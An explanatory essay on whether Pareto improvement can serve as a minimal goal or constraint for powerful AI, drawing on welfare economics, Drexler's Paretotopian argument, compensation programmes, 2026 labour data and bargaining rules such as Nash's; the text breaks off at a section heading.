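# Pareto improvement as a minimal goal for powerful AI

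## What a Pareto improvement is and why it appeals as a goal for AI

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. The name comes from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. Economists have long used the idea to judge one state of affairs better than another without deciding whose interests matter more. Some writers on AI have since proposed that a very powerful AI system, or the whole transition to a world with such systems, should aim for Pareto improvements. AI could then do people some good before anyone has settled how to trade one person's interests against another's.

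The proposals respond to a practical difficulty in telling a machine what to do. One approach is to prohibit certain actions. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes under the name "davidad", has worked on a version in which an AI must not cross people's "boundaries", roughly the line between what goes on inside a person and what goes on outside. Engineers might be able to state such a rule mathematically, and it would cover much of what people fear from AI, but it gives the AI very little reason to help anybody. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), a post that Dalrymple endorsed, says that an AI built this way could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple mentions a surgeon's knife. Without some protocol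 for consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop an operation that the patient wants. He also agrees that designers would probably have to add clean water, clean air and a short list of other good things separately.

In a 2022 sketch, he imagined a purely protective AI, a "night watchman," whose score depends on the citizen who fares worst. The score counts violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in basic natural resources. The best possible score is zero, so once nobody suffers a violation and everyone has the basic resources, the night watchman has no incentive to improve anyone's life further.

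At the other extreme, designers could try to specify everything that makes a life or a world good and have the AI pursue it. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, begins with the problem that value is "fragile and hard to specify". He proposes postponing the full specification and specifying only the absence of catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded jobs such as supplying clean water. Even if a specification were complete, people would disagree about what is good, and an AI that acted on one party's full theory would be imposing it on the rest.

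A *Pareto requirement*, the rule that an AI may bring about only Pareto improvements over a stated *baseline*, looks like a middle way. The baseline is the state or course of events against which each person's gains and losses are measured. Curing a willing cancer patient makes the patient better off, so the rule permits it if nobody else is made worse off. No one has to compare the value of that patient's life with anyone else's.

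### Utility, comparison and the formal definition

Economists use a number, called *utility*, to represent how good an outcome is for a person, or how much the person prefers it. *Ordinal* utility represents only how the person ranks outcomes. If Ana likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 describe her preferences just as well as 100, 2, 1. *Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the gaps between the numbers, so it can show that the step from water to coffee matters twice as much to Ana as the step from coffee to tea.

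Neither kind connects Ana's scale with Ben's. Connecting them takes an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's gain or loss is larger or smaller than another's, such as that Ben's migraine is worse than Ana's stubbed toe. *Aggregation* goes further and combines different people's interests into one ranking, so that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. A city aggregates when it demolishes a family's house because the new road will save thousands of commuters ten minutes a day.

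The definition of a Pareto improvement needs only ordinal utility. Write u_i(x) for the utility of person i in outcome x, and b for the baseline. Then x is a Pareto improvement on b if

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(b) for every person i, and u_i(x) > u_i(b) for at least one person i.

Each inequality sets a person's utility beside that same person's utility in another outcome, and never beside anyone else's. Suppose that an AI can leave three people at the baseline or bring about one of five other outcomes:

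| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Pareto improvement on the baseline? | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | No |
| P | 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Q | 7 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 4 | 5 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| S | 12 | 5 | 1 | No | Yes |
| S, and Ana pays Cleo | 6 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Multiplying every number in Cleo's column by ten leaves all the answers in the last two columns the same, but it changes how the rows rank by total. With the numbers above, S has the highest total, 18. After the multiplication it has the lowest, 27, compared with 48 for the baseline. Cleo's preferences don't determine the size of her units relative to Ana's, so adding the columns requires choosing an exchange rate between people, which the Pareto comparison doesn't need.

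A Pareto improvement is easily confused with a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, which is one that allows no further Pareto improvement. S is efficient because every alternative is worse for Ana, but it is disastrous for Cleo and is not a Pareto improvement on the baseline. Efficiency depends on how an outcome compares with the other possible outcomes, not on how it compares with people's starting points, as improvement does. An AI that aimed only at efficiency could therefore choose S and still meet its goal.

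S is, however, a *potential Pareto improvement*, also called a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, meaning that its winners could compensate its losers and still gain, whether or not they do. In the last row, Ana pays and all three end up above the baseline. If Ana keeps her money, Cleo stays at 1, but S is still a potential Pareto improvement.

### From Pareto to the "new welfare economics"

Pareto reached the idea after colleagues objected to one of his proofs, as Mornati (2013) recounts in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*. In 1894 he set out to prove that free competition gives a society the greatest possible satisfaction, and his proof added together the satisfactions of different people. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone replied that these quantities are of different kinds and can't be added. Pareto's revised proof tracked each person's gain or loss separately, in amounts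 of a single good. By 1906, in his *Manual*, he was defining the maximum for a society as a position from which any small change benefits some people and harms others.

Pareto's definition settled less than he had hoped. He favoured free markets, but he had to conclude that economics alone could not show whether private property or collectivism was the better route to his maximum. When he turned to sociology, he allowed interpersonal comparisons again. In a 1913 article, he had the government weight the gains and losses of different citizens according to some objective, such as the prosperity of the community.

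English economists, meanwhile, mostly continued to add up different people's satisfaction. They reasoned that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a transfer from rich to poor raises the total. Lionel Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected to the argument's comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A or watch what A does, but no question or observation can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste, a claim one could call hateful but could not show to be false.

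According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins later explained that he had meant only to clarify that such comparisons are value judgments, and that he considered them useful and necessary. Even so, Roy Harrod pointed out in 1938 that Robbins's argument put economists who wished to give advice in an awkward position. HET Website's *The Paretian System* quotes Harrod as saying that, on this view, the economist as adviser is "completely stultified", because almost any policy hurts somebody. For example, landlords lost when Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, in 1846. If nobody may weigh their loss against the gain to everyone else, an economist cannot recommend the repeal.

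The "new welfare economics" was an attempt to give policy advice without comparing different people's welfare. John Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the economist to someone who has to take a temperature with a huge number of thermometers, all working on different principles. Combining the readings requires choosing weights, and equal weights are also a choice. Hicks proposed to concentrate on changes that benefit some people without damaging others, which count as gains "from any point of view". He acknowledged that there are indefinitely many efficient arrangements, which differ in how they distribute wealth. From a given starting point, a society can reach several of them without hurting anyone, because it can divide the increase in different ways, but it can reach others only if somebody loses. In the table, Q and R can be reached without anyone losing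 and S cannot, and the definition gives no ground for choosing between Q and R.

Harrod's Corn Laws example still had real losers. Nicholas Kaldor had replied to Harrod a few months before Hicks wrote, and the *Welfare Economics* entry on Encyclopedia.com gives his test: a new arrangement is an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers. This is called a potential Pareto improvement, and far more changes qualify than under the strict version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two flaws. On plausible ways of computing the payments, the test can rank A above B and also B above A, and it is hard to see why a payment that nobody makes should matter to the people who lose. The ordinary Pareto test is enough when the winners do pay, since everyone then gains. Without payment, the potential test tends to favour the rich, who can offer large sums for what they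 want and then keep the money. Pareto had seen the second flaw. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that in his 1894 article he wanted compensation to count in policy only if it is carried out.

Economists have tried the strict rule and found that they could not use it to judge most public policy. Relaxing the rule meant once again accepting policies that leave some people worse off. Anyone who proposes the strict rule for AI has to hope that a powerful system could find or create improvements that governments could not.

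### Three uses of the idea for AI

Writers on AI use the concept as a limit on permitted actions, as a goal to pursue, and as a political aim for the people who build and govern AI. An objection can rule out one of these uses without weakening another.

If Pareto improvement is only a limit, the AI pursues whatever task it has but discards any plan that would leave someone worse off than the baseline. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, doing nothing satisfies the limit. That makes the limit safe in one respect, but the complaint about boundaries applies here too, because the AI still needs some other reason to help. If Pareto improvement is the goal, the AI has to find such improvements and carry them out, and it fails if it does nothing while a harmless cure is available.

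Dalrymple's 2023 list includes an ethical duty about "pivotal processes", which in his plan are large AI-driven interventions to end the period in which AI threatens a catastrophe. Any that people propose should come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements" for every citizen. This duty limits which interventions are acceptable. He would also make Pareto improvement a target for software, by having a program search for a bargain among the differing wishes of the people with a stake in the result. One of his reasons is practical, since engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. Because the standard is only "as close as possible", a process that met it might still leave some people worse off.

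The political aim comes largely from Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about the long-term prospects of technology. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) urged his audience to plan for futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer, early enough that governments have the plans ready when AI makes business as usual untenable. He wanted policies that would be acceptable to the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires, and would also make the rural poor well-off. In his 2024 article of the same title, he calls such futures "Paretotopian outcomes", in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. He thinks they may be achievable because AI could multiply the resources available to share.

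A political programme can aim to benefit almost everyone, because a coalition can survive a few losers and may find ways to compensate them later. An AI bound by a strict Pareto requirement must reject any plan that leaves a single person worse off, even if it helps everyone else. Designers could loosen the rule to "almost everyone", but they would then have to decide who may lose and how much, which is the kind of decision they adopted the rule to avoid.

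*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, lists several even earlier decisions that his plan leaves open. These include who the stakeholders are (countries, religions, companies, people not yet born), who represents them and with what weight, and how to evaluate what each of them gains or loses in each scenario. In the table of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the answers were already in place. Only three people counted, the baseline was 4 for each of them, and the numbers measured something, though it is disputed whether anyone can define "better off" without a value judgment. An AI in the world would start with none of these answers. That leaves open which judgments people must supply before the rule can apply at all, and whether those are any easier to agree on than the ones it was meant to replace.

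## Whether AI could produce gains large enough for everyone to share

Those judgments would matter little if AI could find hardly any Pareto improvements. Economists gave up on the strict rule because they found so few, and an AI bound by it in the same economy could rarely act. The main reason to expect more comes from Eric Drexler, who thinks AI could make the world so much richer that powerful people and states would gain little by taking more than a fair share.

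### Drexler's argument and its arithmetic

In his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler points out that AI research is a collection of tasks, some of which software already does. As AI takes over more of them, its development speeds up, and later it can automate most other kinds of production. He uses a thousandfold increase in resources as his example, without deriving the figure. His 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, contrasts this with ordinary world growth of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, an economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so no government has had to plan for an increase on that scale. Drexler thinks AI could bring such an increase soon enough to affect decisions.

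His second premise is that a recipient's utility grows as the logarithm of their resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. In the talk he adopts the logarithm "for illustrative purposes" and doesn't defend it at length.

Finally, Drexler argues that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take almost everything gives all the others a reason to resist, and it could lose far more in the resulting conflict than it stood to gain from the extra share. A party that aims for a division the others consider reasonably fair is more likely to get it. He concludes that a fair share is each party's best bet, even if that party cares nothing about the others.

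An example with two parties shows how the premises work together. Each party starts with 0.5 out of a total of 1, and its utility is the natural logarithm of what it holds. The table gives the change in utility from the start, first if the parties split the new total equally and then if one takes 90%.

| Total grows to | Equal split, each party | 90% grab, the grabber | 90% grab, the other party | Chance of failure at which grabbing stops paying |
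|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 10 | +2.30 | +2.89 | +0.69 | 20% |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 | 8% |

The last column assumes that a failed grab puts the grabber back at 0.5, for a gain of zero. After thousandfold growth, sharing gives a certain gain of 6.91, while a grab that fails with probability p gives an average gain of (1 − p) × 7.50. The grab is better only if p is below 1 − 6.91/7.50, or about 8%. After growth of 50%, the threshold is 59%, so a party with an even chance of success would do better by trying.

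A successful grab has the same advantage over an equal split in every row of the table, because ninety per cent is 1.8 times fifty per cent and ln 1.8 is 0.59 at any scale. In a richer world, though, each party has more to lose by putting its share at risk. That risk would weigh more heavily still if a failed grab left the grabber worse off than at the start. If failure led to a war that left the grabber with a tenth of its original holdings, for example, the threshold would be 18% in the first row and 6% in the last.

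Once the total passes 5, even the party left with 10% has more than the 0.5 it started with, so the grab is itself a Pareto improvement on the starting point. A Pareto requirement with that baseline would permit it. In Drexler's model, only the fear of failure deters the grab, and a government or an AI that was sure of winning would have no such fear.

### The view from the starting point

In a note to the 2024 essay, Drexler acknowledges a difficulty with the logarithm. He writes that most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall, although the formula values the two equally. He infers that the value people put on an outcome depends on their position when they consider it. To a party that has 0.5, holdings of 500 and 900 look much alike, but a party that already has 500 may find the other 400 a good deal more tempting. The argument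 therefore works only if the parties face something close to a single decision before the growth arrives, which Drexler says is not the same as a series of small decisions.

A gain of about a thousandfold could come from seventeen successive increases of 50%. If a party whose grab fails loses only the growth from the current step, it faces the 59% threshold in the table's first row at each step and never faces the threshold in the last row. Parties that expect to deal with each other again have a reason for restraint that the table omits, because a cheated partner can refuse the next deal.

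AI capabilities may well keep rising over years, with several companies and countries near the front, without anyone ever facing one grand decision. The incentive to share would then need another source, and easier bargaining could be one. Many agreements that would benefit every party never happen because the parties can't find each other, don't know what they would accept, or can't check whether the others keep their word. AI representatives could negotiate on people's behalf at very little cost, and secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors could show whether each side had done what it promised. A coalition that made many such agreements could spend part of the surplus on defence, making it more attractive for outsiders to join than to attack.

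The agreements would still favour those who start with more. If one party has twice as much as another and both double their holdings every year, the poorer party is always one year behind, which it may not mind. At that rate, a party with 10% of the total trails a party with 90% by a little over three years. But such a coalition fails if one actor gets so far ahead that it can overpower everyone else. The calculation also assumes that everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, which a person whose only asset is a job can't count on.

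Drexler's other qualifications limit his conclusion more than his plan. His promise of gains for "(almost) everyone" allows for some people to lose. He also sets aside the "deep disruptions of human affairs" he expects in any future with such technology, and he considers it moot in practice whether a realistic future is preferable overall to the present. His argument is about resources. Someone whose trade or community disappears could have a thousand times the income and still prefer their old life. Growth does even less for people who want status or power over others, since in the 2018 talk the billionaires are still the richest and build starships, while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft.

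### Appetites that growth does not satisfy

Someone with logarithmic preferences cares less and less about each further unit of resources. Preferences can also be *linear* in resources, meaning that twice as much is worth twice as much. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want more and more shrines to their own image. An altruist who wants to create as many happy lives as possible may have linear preferences too.

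With linear utility and thousandfold growth, an equal split adds 499.5 to each party's holdings, while successfully grabbing 90% adds 899.5. Grabbing has the higher expected utility until the chance of failure reaches about 44%. More growth barely lowers this threshold, which never falls below four-ninths however large the total becomes. A state that wants resources in order to outmatch a rival is even harder to satisfy, because it wants the larger share and growth can't give that to both sides.

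Few people today act as if they want galaxies, perhaps only because they can't afford them. Forethought argue that people who grow very rich will first satisfy the wants that fade quickly, then spend the rest on whatever wants fade slowest. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of what they spend on ordinary living, plus 0.01 for every unit they spend on shrines. Until they spend 100 units on living, spending a little more on it is worth more to them than spending the same amount on shrines, so with today's 0.5 they behave exactly like the parties in the table. With 500, they would spend 100 on living and 400 on shrines. For them the equal split is worth +9.30 and the grab +13.30, which raises the threshold from 8% to 30%. A desire too weak to affect their behavior today would therefore undo much of what growth was supposed to achieve.

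A good bargain is sometimes possible even with linear preferences. If one group wants a comfortable civilisation and another wants as many happy beings as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Bargains are much harder when both sides want unlimited amounts of the same resources. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but worship different gods, and can't use the same resources for both.

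In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill warns that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall far short of what was possible. Somebody with linear preferences might see even a thousandfold gain as falling far short. The gain would leave them better off, so it would still count towards a Pareto improvement, but they would have a strong reason to hold out for more.

Agreeing on a division early may help for a second reason, besides Drexler's. A person with mixed preferences who bargained now might get most of what they want from the things that soon satisfy them. Once very rich, the same person would already have those things and would bargain only over the things they can never get enough of.

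Shared values might also make the gains larger. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. If each person values the simulations a thousand times as much per unit as the shared good, each will choose simulations when acting alone. But if they all switch together, each gets a million times as much of the shared good as their own galaxy could supply, which leaves them a thousand times better off by their own standards. Each person would still prefer that everyone else switch while they keep their simulations. The essay argues that this free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent through voluntary contracts, and suggests taxation as the main remedy. It also notes that the result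 doesn't hold for some plausible preferences, including those of people who always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good.

A powerful party that always wants more could still share the gains, but it has less reason of its own to do so. Someone else may then have to make sure that those who lose out are compensated.

### Compensation that nobody pays

In the two-party model, compensation takes a rapidly shrinking share of the total as the total grows. If one party took everything, restoring the other to its original 0.5 would require a third of a total of 1.5, but only one part in 2,000 of a total of 1,000. Growth on that scale would easily pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, whether or not anyone compensated the losers.

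The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and that reversing it can then pass too. Suppose a village can run either a bakery or a vineyard. Ana values a loaf at 2 and a bottle of wine at 1, while Ben values a loaf at 1 and a bottle at 2.

| | Ana has | Ben has | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 1 loaf | 3 loaves, 2 bottles | 2 | 7 |
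| Vineyard | 2 loaves, 3 bottles | 1 bottle | 7 | 2 |
| Vineyard, and Ana gives Ben her bottles | 2 loaves | 4 bottles | 4 | 8 |
| Bakery, and Ben gives Ana his loaves | 4 loaves | 2 bottles | 8 | 4 |

Switching from the bakery to the vineyard hurts Ben. But Ana could give him her three bottles, and both would then be better off than they were with the bakery, so the switch passes. Suppose the village makes the switch and Ana keeps her bottles. Switching back would hurt Ana, but Ben could give her his three loaves, and both would then be better off than they were with the vineyard, so switching back passes too. A planner who relied on the test without requiring compensation could keep switching the village back and forth forever.

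The cycle ends if Ana actually compensates Ben. Once she has given him the bottles, his utility is 8, and he could get that from the bakery's output only by taking all of it and leaving Ana with nothing.

Economists disagree about how often reversals happen in practice. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe argued in 2012 that when production possibilities are fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*, a later correction, qualifies that claim but still holds that reversals are impractical in many cases where production possibilities change.

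Reversals need at least two goods. Drexler's model has only one, so a thousandfold increase in that good is simply an increase in the total. But AI might multiply software and manufactured goods a thousandfold without increasing the supply of seafront land. Whether the total has then grown, and by how much, depends on the prices used to add the goods together, which depend partly on who has the money.

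### When technical progress leaves no one worse off

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show only that technology can make everybody better off. They try to establish when it actually would. In their ideal case, people can buy insurance against new technology before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. If a machine later replaces the workers, the inventors pay them under the contract, and everyone benefits from the progress. No such insurance exists, because nobody can write a contract about a machine that nobody has thought of, and by the time workers can describe the danger they have to pay a high premium. On this view, a government that taxes the winners and pays the losers does roughly what a perfect insurance market would have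 done.

Without the insurance, progress still benefits everyone if redistribution costs nothing and the government carries it out. If redistribution is costly, it may reduce output so much that workers remain worse off even after the payments. Workers who oppose the technology are then acting rationally. Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly hopeful that the cost can be kept low. In their model of machines that replace labour, the long-run gains go to the owners of whatever the economy can't produce more of. A government can tax something in fixed supply, such as land, without reducing its supply, and can use the revenue to compensate workers.

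Even if redistribution costs nothing, other faults in the economy can keep new technology from benefiting everyone. Around the start of the twentieth century, better farming methods made crop prices collapse. Many farmers' land lost its value, and they couldn't borrow enough to move to the cities. They also stopped buying what city factories made, so workers in both places suffered. Inventors also choose projects for private profit, and some profitable projects reduce what a society can achieve. Korinek and Stiglitz give high-frequency trading as an example, though they doubt that most AI innovation is like this.

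They also doubt that very rich innovators will share voluntarily. A promise to support workers once the innovators are rich enough is not very credible if they never feel quite rich enough, and in the meantime they can spend money resisting taxes. *Convergence and Compromise* gives figures that support this doubt. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income.

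Korinek and Stiglitz also concede that clear Pareto improvements become very hard to find if an economist considers every single person, because even an ordinary good invention ruins some competitor. They therefore recommend looking at broad groups, such as skilled and unskilled workers, with a safety net for individuals who lose out. This is sensible advice for a government, but it would bring aggregation back into a Pareto requirement for an AI, since a group can gain on average while some of its members lose.

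Another possibility is to develop technologies that create fewer losers in the first place. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering innovation does more good where safety nets work badly. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but past a certain point the benefits of steering decline and the best policy relies more on redistribution.

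### Sixty years of trade adjustment assistance

The United States has tried to compensate people who lost out from a change that economists expected to make the country richer overall. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. President Kennedy wanted it to accompany lower tariffs, and it became law in 1962. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay workers up to 75% of their old wage for a year, and it offered free training. To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials interpreted this so strictly that in more than six years they approved none of the 26 applications they received.

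Congress loosened the programme's rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers as eligible between 1975 and 1981. Under the Reagan administration, the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in both 1981 and 1982. The economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Trade unions had long called it "burial insurance". It lapsed in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it.

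Researchers disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it did reach. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) evaluated the program for the Department of Labor in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*. According to Leibenluft, they estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making freer trade politically possible. After four years, participants had nearly caught up with comparable unemployed workers in employment and earnings but hadn't recovered what they lost while training. The study period included the Great Recession, and four years may have been too short to see the full benefit.

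Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* uses the fact that some investigators approved many more cases than others, so a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on who happened to handle the case. Using data on 300,000 workers, Hyman finds that approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. This method gives better evidence of cause and effect than simply comparing participants with nonparticipants, who may have differed in ways the data don't show.

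Both studies, however, compare displaced workers with other displaced workers, so they can show whether the programme helped but not whether it made up for the loss. A Pareto improvement over a world without the imports would require each worker to do at least as well as if they had kept their old job. An extra $50,000 could fall well short of that, and many workers got nothing.

The programme failed mostly in its delivery, and greater wealth wouldn't automatically fix that. Officials spent years deciding who had lost a job for a qualifying reason, and support for the programme rose and fell with the politics of each trade deal. Leibenluft expects that asking why someone lost a job will be even less useful with AI, which could affect jobs in nearly every industry, and suggests that most help should be open to all displaced workers, whatever the reason. The old programme's wage insurance gives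 some encouragement. Workers over 50 could claim part of the gap between their old and new pay, and a later study found that this raised their earnings by $18,000 over four years and returned more to the government than it cost.

### The evidence on AI and jobs in 2026

Economists have not yet detected large losses in total employment from AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in American payroll records through June 2026, but it did find a widening gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in less exposed ones. This left their employment in the most exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Firms had mainly hired fewer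 young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller difference. EIG (2026), an American policy group, judged the diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier version of the study, which put the relative decline at 16%. Other evidence does point to AI, since the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

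According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, better-paid office work was still growing, but only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar roles with higher median pay. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. However, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still expanding.

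If AI is responsible for even part of these changes, a programme like the American one would miss many of the people who lost. A graduate whom no firm hires has no lost job to claim for. A call-centre worker in a middle-income country may end up in a worse-paid job because of a foreign company's software, and her government may have no way to tax that company's profits to compensate her.

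## Choosing among Pareto improvements without adding up interests

If growth and compensation make Pareto improvements common, an AI bound by a Pareto requirement will usually have many to choose from, and they will favour different people. The definition of a Pareto improvement gives no way to choose among them, just as it gave no way to choose between Q and R for Ana, Ben and Cleo. The AI has to do nothing or choose on some other basis, which will determine who gains.

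Programmers already face a small version of this problem. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) considers two software agents that can shorten their travel times across a network by cooperating. Several joint plans can remain even after the programmer discards every plan that is worse for both agents than some other plan. Among those that remain, one agent travels faster only if the other travels more slowly. The paper compares four well-known rules from bargaining theory for choosing among them.

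### Two people and four options

Suppose that two people each start with a utility of 2, and that an AI can bring about any one of four changes.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Pareto improvement? | Total | Total if person 2's numbers are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 22 |
| A | 11 | 3 | Yes | 14 | 41 |
| B | 3 | 10 | Yes | 13 | 103 |
| C | 8 | 8 | Yes | 16 | 88 |
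| D | 20 | 1.9 | No | 21.9 | 39 |

The Pareto requirement, applied to outcomes, rules out D because person 2 loses 0.1, even though person 1 gains 18. Of the three options that pass, C has the largest total. But if person 2's numbers are multiplied by ten, as Cleo's were earlier, B has the largest total.

Calling C the fair choice because both people get 8 assumes that the two eights mean they do equally well, which is an interpersonal comparison. On the second scale, C gives them 8 and 80.

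An AI that refuses to choose among A, B and C isn't neutral either, because it leaves both people at the baseline. The requirement allows this, but both people would prefer any of the three.

### The order of steps

An AI could try to avoid the choice by carrying out each improvement as it finds it. It would never weigh one person against the other, but the order of its discoveries would determine who gets what. Suppose it discovers A in January, carries it out, and measures later changes from there. When it discovers C in March, C would leave person 1 three units worse off, so it no longer counts as an improvement. B doesn't either, so person 2 stays at 3. If the AI had discovered C first, both people would have stayed at 8, and A would no longer have counted as an improvement.

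People can influence that order. A company that operates the AI could ask it to look first for improvements that especially benefit the company. Once the AI carried one out, it could not make any later change that took back part of the company's gain.

The AI could instead compare every step with the original (2, 2). C would then remain available after A, but the AI could also take back people's gains. It could move from A to B, cutting person 1 from 11 to 3, and then back to A, since both positions would pass the test. Waiting until all the options are known would solve this, but everyone would stay at 2 in the meantime, and an AI that keeps inventing new options might wait forever.

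### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published a rule that chooses among improvements without putting different people's utilities on a common scale. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what each party to a negotiation gets if they reach no agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. If person i gets x_i under an agreement and d_i without one, the rule maximises

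(x_1 − d_1) × (x_2 − d_2) × … × (x_n − d_n)

among the agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

With the baseline as the disagreement point, the product is 9 × 1 = 9 for A, 1 × 8 = 8 for B and 6 × 6 = 36 for C. Multiplying person 2's utilities by ten multiplies all three products by ten, so the rule still selects C.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the Nash solution with two alternatives. The *egalitarian* solution maximises the smallest gain. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Here person 1 can gain at most 9 and person 2 at most 8. C gives them two-thirds and three-quarters of those amounts, so making the fractions exactly equal requires a lottery.

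| Rule | Choice on the original scale | Choice with person 2's utilities multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | C | B |
| Egalitarian | C | A |
| Nash | C | C |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | C, with a 9% chance of A | C, with a 9% chance of A |

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains that the Nash rule measures each person's improvement relative to that person's own benchmark. The rule can therefore trade one person's interests against another's without a common unit. For example, it would rank a further option worth (11, 6.5) above C. Person 1's gain would be 9, which is 50% larger than under C, and person 2's would be 4.5, which is 25% smaller, but the product of the gains would rise from 36 to 40.5. The rule is therefore a form of aggregation, although it never takes anyone below the baseline.

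The rule also contains a judgment about fairness. Nash derived it from four conditions: the agreement must be efficient, the units must not matter, removing options the parties would not have chosen must make no difference, and parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally. Without the last condition, the parties could also use a weighted version, which raises each person's gain to a power, called a weight, before multiplying. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines the ordinary Nash solution as the special case with equal weights. If the two weights add up to one, the weighted version selects A when person 1's weight is above about 0.82, and B when person 2's is above about 0.86.

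Equal weights don't guarantee a result that most people would call fair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two people dividing a pie. One is risk-neutral, with utility equal to their share, x. The other is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of their share, √(1 − x). The Nash product, x√(1 − x), is largest when x is two-thirds, so the risk-averse person gets a third of the pie. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, that person would get about 38%. People are often risk-averse because they have little to fall back on, and the Nash rule could give them less for that reason.

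A defender could reply that two patient people who took turns making offers would reach roughly the same division by themselves. That is a good reason to expect them to accept the division, but a poor person may accept a third of the pie because holding out for half is too risky.

### Dalrymple's lottery

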